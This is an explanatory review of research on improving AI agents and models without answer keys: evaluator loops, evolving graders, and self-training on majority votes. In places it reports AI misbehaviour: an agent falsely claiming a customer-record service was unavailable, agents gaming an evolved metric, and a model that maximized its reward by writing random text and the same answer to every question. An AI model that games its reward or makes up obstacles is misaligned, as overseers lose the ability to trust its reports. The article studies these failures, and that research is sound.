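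In one marketing task, the agent had to send a press release to contacts listed in a spreadsheet. In both initial attempts, it failed to read the spreadsheet and sent nothing. The evaluator tried a different operation and retrieved the rows. The editor turned this finding into an instruction for the actor and a check for the evaluator to run whenever an actor says a file is unavailable. In the second round, the proposed actor sent the release to three outlets, and its attempt passed the benchmark's checks, which the loop had no access to.

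Lin and colleagues used three sets of tasks: 600 office workflows from AutomationBench, 97 banking conversations, and 133 professional documents from GDPval. They compared their method with a search called the Huxley–Gödel Machine (HGM), which tries out successive rewrites of an agent, and ran that search both with and without benchmark scores. The table gives pass rates for the first two sets and rubric scores for the third, averaged over three runs:

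| Method | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| HGM without scores | 31.8% | 41.2% | 78.0% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| HGM with benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Of the 14.7 points gained over a single attempt on AutomationBench, 8.9 come from making six attempts and choosing among them. Most of the other 5.8 seem to come from choosing better. Lin and colleagues gave the initial evaluator and the final evaluators the same six ordinary attempts at each task. The initial evaluator picked a passing attempt on 31.2% of tasks and the final evaluators on 35.8%, a gain of 4.6 points without any change to the actor, though results varied by about 2 points from run to run.

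Inspection with tools also helped. The pass rate fell to 34.3% when the evaluator could only read the existing record of each attempt, and to 35.4% when it could use tools but its harness stayed fixed. The drop to 35.4% is smaller than the variation between runs, but both changes lowered the average on all three sets of tasks.

The loop had a strict rule for adopting a new actor, and it rejected 374 (89%) of the 419 proposed changes that made the output worse. Still, of the accepted changes that affected the score, 22% lowered it.

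Both harnesses reset after every task, so these figures measure improvement within a single task. Lin and colleagues have not tested whether an agent could carry its new checks over to the next one.

### What does it cost to withhold the scores?

On AutomationBench, Verify by Doing finished 5.6 points below the search that used benchmark scores, and on banking it finished 6.9 points below. These gaps can't be attributed solely to the lack of external feedback, because the search with scores chooses its final output by the same grade that Lin and colleagues then report.

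Using a grader to pick out any passing attempt raises the result even if the agent never improves, as did using correct labels to decide when the 2023 models should stop. An agent that passes a task 10% of the time would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of passing at least once in six independent attempts.

The fixed set of six attempts gives an idea of this effect's size. The revised evaluators found a passing attempt on 35.8% of tasks, so a selector with the true grades would have found one on at least as many. The search with scores reached 42.6%, which is 20.3 points above a single attempt, and selection by grade could account for at least 13.5 of those points.

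The two HGM searches are a closer comparison because they use the same search method. Without scores, the pass rate was 10.8 points lower on AutomationBench and 15.2 points lower on banking, but the higher figures still benefit from selection by grade. The smaller gap of 5.6 points could even understate how much withholding scores lowers the pass rate, since Verify by Doing might do better with scores than HGM does. A fairer test would run one loop with and without scores, then try both finished agents on new tasks without giving either one scores.

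### Evaluators anchored by a few labels

A middle option between full scores and none is for a developer to use a small labelled set to keep the evaluator accurate and let the evaluator guide the agent. One reason to improve the evaluator is that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it", as the researcher Alex Iacob puts it in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). But if the evaluator changes freely, the agent can appear to improve because the rubric has become easier to satisfy. *DecoEvo*, a system that refines an agent and its rubric together, has to guard against this.

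*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into stages. During each stage, one fixed evaluator grades every agent, while the system tests rival evaluators against held-out labels, such as accept-or-reject decisions on research papers or human grades for olympiad proofs. A rival replaces the current evaluator at the end of the stage only if it matches those labels better. If it does, the system deletes all results that depended on the old evaluator, because they reflect a different standard.

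The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on its record. An evaluator that gets 8 of 10 items right scores about 0.53, while one that gets 75 of 100 right scores about 0.67, so a short lucky streak is not enough to win the comparison.

On the software benchmark DeepSWE, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to a search that already used the benchmark's tests. The pass rate on held-out tasks was 82.1% with the reviewer and 75.0% without it. Both figures are multiples of 1/28, so the difference may be only a few tasks.

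Writing research papers is closer to having no answer key, because only the reviewing task has labels. The share of papers accepted by a panel of four automated reviewers rose from 21.8% with a fixed evaluator to 40.5%. The absolute rates mean little, because individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same writer's papers and no human reviewed any of them.

The reviewer from the search with a fixed evaluator accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the AI papers that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds of paper. But half of the labelled human papers deserved acceptance, according to their labels. With an acceptance rate of 32% and an accuracy of 80%, this reviewer must reject about 19 of every 50 good papers and accept only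 about 1 of every 50 bad ones. Equal acceptance rates are also the right target only if the AI papers were as good as the human ones, which we can't determine from the labels.

An agent refined with an evolving grader averaged 4.33 points out of 7 on proofs, against 4.07 for a system built by hand. The panel that scored the proofs included that grader. When Iacob and colleagues left it out, the agent averaged 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08, so the agent's lead depended on the grader that had evolved alongside it.

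*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer labels. Its system, Double Ratchet, has two loops. The first builds a metric by searching for combinations of small fault detectors that agree with ten labelled reference items. A further labelled set, which this loop never reads, serves as an audit. The second loop then uses the metric to refine an agent's skills.

Zhang and colleagues ran that second loop with the evolved metric and also with the true answers or, for reports, the best available rubric. Across programming, database queries and report writing, the evolved metric produced 88–110% of the gain on held-out tasks that the answers or rubric did. This comes closer to a fair test of how much improvement is lost by withholding the answer key, although the loop did have its ten labels. Figures above 100% presumably reflect noise or faults in the rubric.

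Ten labelled items can't establish that a metric is accurate. A metric that is wrong on 26% of cases would still agree with all ten about 5% of the time. But the items do seem to prevent a worse failure. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards around them, the metric degenerated into a detector that no longer measured anything. In report writing, the agent also developed skills that gamed the metric despite the labels. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed the problem. Afterwards, a judge informed of the task preferred the refined reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

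### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Training can also do without labels. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, have a model answer each question 32 times and treat its most common answer as correct:

reward = 1 if the attempt gives the most common answer, otherwise 0

The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning. If 10 of 16 attempts answer 42 and the other 6 answer 36, each attempt that answered 42 gets an advantage of +0.375 and each that answered 36 gets −0.625. Training therefore makes 42 more common, whether or not it is right.

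Other methods reward confidence directly, for instance through the average log-probability the model assigns to its own words. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all such rewards basically sharpen the model's initial preferences, so that answers it already favours become more frequent.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy a good deal. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on 70 questions and 20% of the time on 30 others, where it usually gives one particular wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, because it now gets all of the 70 right and none of the 30. The model could have reached the same 70% before training by answering each question many times and taking a vote, so training has removed the need for repeated attempts without teaching the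 model to solve anything new.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three collections of mathematics problems without the correct answers, then tested it on separate competition questions. Its accuracy peaked at about double its starting level with every collection. With two of them, the peak essentially matched that of a model trained with the correct answers.

Some gains from training a model on its own majority answers probably have little to do with mathematics. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), Qwen-3-4B went from 0.0% to 36.4% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) after this kind of training. The model is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from a reward that contains none. Responses were limited to 2,560 tokens, so it may mostly have learned to finish within that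 limit.

### How agreement collapses

It might seem that a developer could make the majority more reliable by collecting more answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why this works only for some questions. They separate two errors. The vote may miss the model's usual answer by chance, or the usual answer may itself be wrong. With two possible answers, m attempts and a probability ρ that any one attempt is right, they give this limit on the first error:

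P(the vote misses the model's usual answer) ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

More attempts make this error vanish, which helps if the usual answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. The chance that the majority is right works out as follows:

| Chance that one attempt is right | 1 attempt | 11 attempts | 31 attempts | 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 87% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 13% | 2% |

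Wang and colleagues point out that you generally can't tell from the model's own answers which row a question belongs to, because a wrong answer that the model strongly prefers produces the same near-unanimous vote as a right one. Their training method makes smaller updates when the vote is close, so it deals only with errors where the vote is close.

When the majority answer is wrong, training on it makes the error harder to undo. Each update makes the wrong answer more common, which widens its majority in the next vote, and eventually the right answer may stop appearing. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this failure.

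Longer training can also make a model fail questions it used to answer correctly. On the third collection, of about 17,400 problems, Shafayat and colleagues' model at first improved as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It peaked after about 400–600 steps, at roughly 75% of the other model's final performance. Then its test accuracy collapsed, and at the same moment its reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This strategy maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

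He et al. found the same rise and fall with every reward of this type they tested. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and much less on engineering choices. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. The method is therefore safer for briefly adapting a model to a particular set of problems than for long training runs.

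There are two other ways to delay the damage. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training at peak performance, which a developer can find with a small labelled validation set, though the process is then no longer label-free. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes the collapse to a reward that the model being trained produces from a single view of the data. It stabilizes training by adding other views and by separating the reward from the current version of the model. With either remedy, the model still gets no signal that an answer it is confident in is wrong.

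### What outside evidence adds

Liao and colleagues get such information by running code. A second model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's answer. Solutions that pass this check get extra weight in the vote. Suppose 30 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer and 20 give the right one, so a plain vote picks the wrong answer. If 4 of the wrong solutions and 12 of the right ones pass, and each passing solution counts as five votes, the wrong answer gets 46 votes and the right one gets 68, so training rewards the right answer.

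On the 2024 AIME, the small model Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7% before training, 15.8% after training on plain votes and 20.8% with the code check. On MATH-500, an easier set where the majority is more often right, the check raised the score only from 73.0% to 74.6%, which is within the variation between runs. The check also fails when the second model misreads the problem in the same way as the model that wrote the solution, because the program then confirms the wrong answer.

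Agents that act in an environment can learn from the results of their actions. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, built an agent that considers several actions, predicts the result of each and carries out one. It then observes the real result and stores lessons about which actions helped and where its predictions were wrong. The model's weights never change. With Gemma-4-26B, the agent completed 65.7% of ALFWorld's household tasks in a single trial, compared with 20.1% for ReAct, a standard method that proposes one action at a time.

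Another method, which only looks ahead, reached 32.8%, so remembered observations do not account for all of this gain. The benefit also varied, and with the model Qwen3.5-9B on ScienceWorld, a set of simple simulated experiments, Lu and colleagues' agent did slightly worse than ReAct (32.2% against 34.4%).

All of these observations can contradict the agent. In one of Lin and colleagues' sales tasks, an actor reported that the customer-record service was unavailable, and the evaluator accepted the excuse without testing it. In the next round, a new actor updated the record, and checking the saved data confirmed the change. Another copy of the same model, asked for its opinion, might well have repeated the excuse, because copies of a model often share errors.

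An evaluator can still misinterpret evidence. In a finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's save time for the report's business date. It therefore put all six invoices in the oldest overdue category, and the system replaced a correct report with a wrong one.

Gathering evidence by trial also requires an environment that the developer can reset. Verify by Doing has its agent attempt each task up to six times, which is harmless in a simulated office. A company can't send a customer six versions of an invoice to find out which one is right, so it would need a realistic copy of its systems for the agent to practise on.
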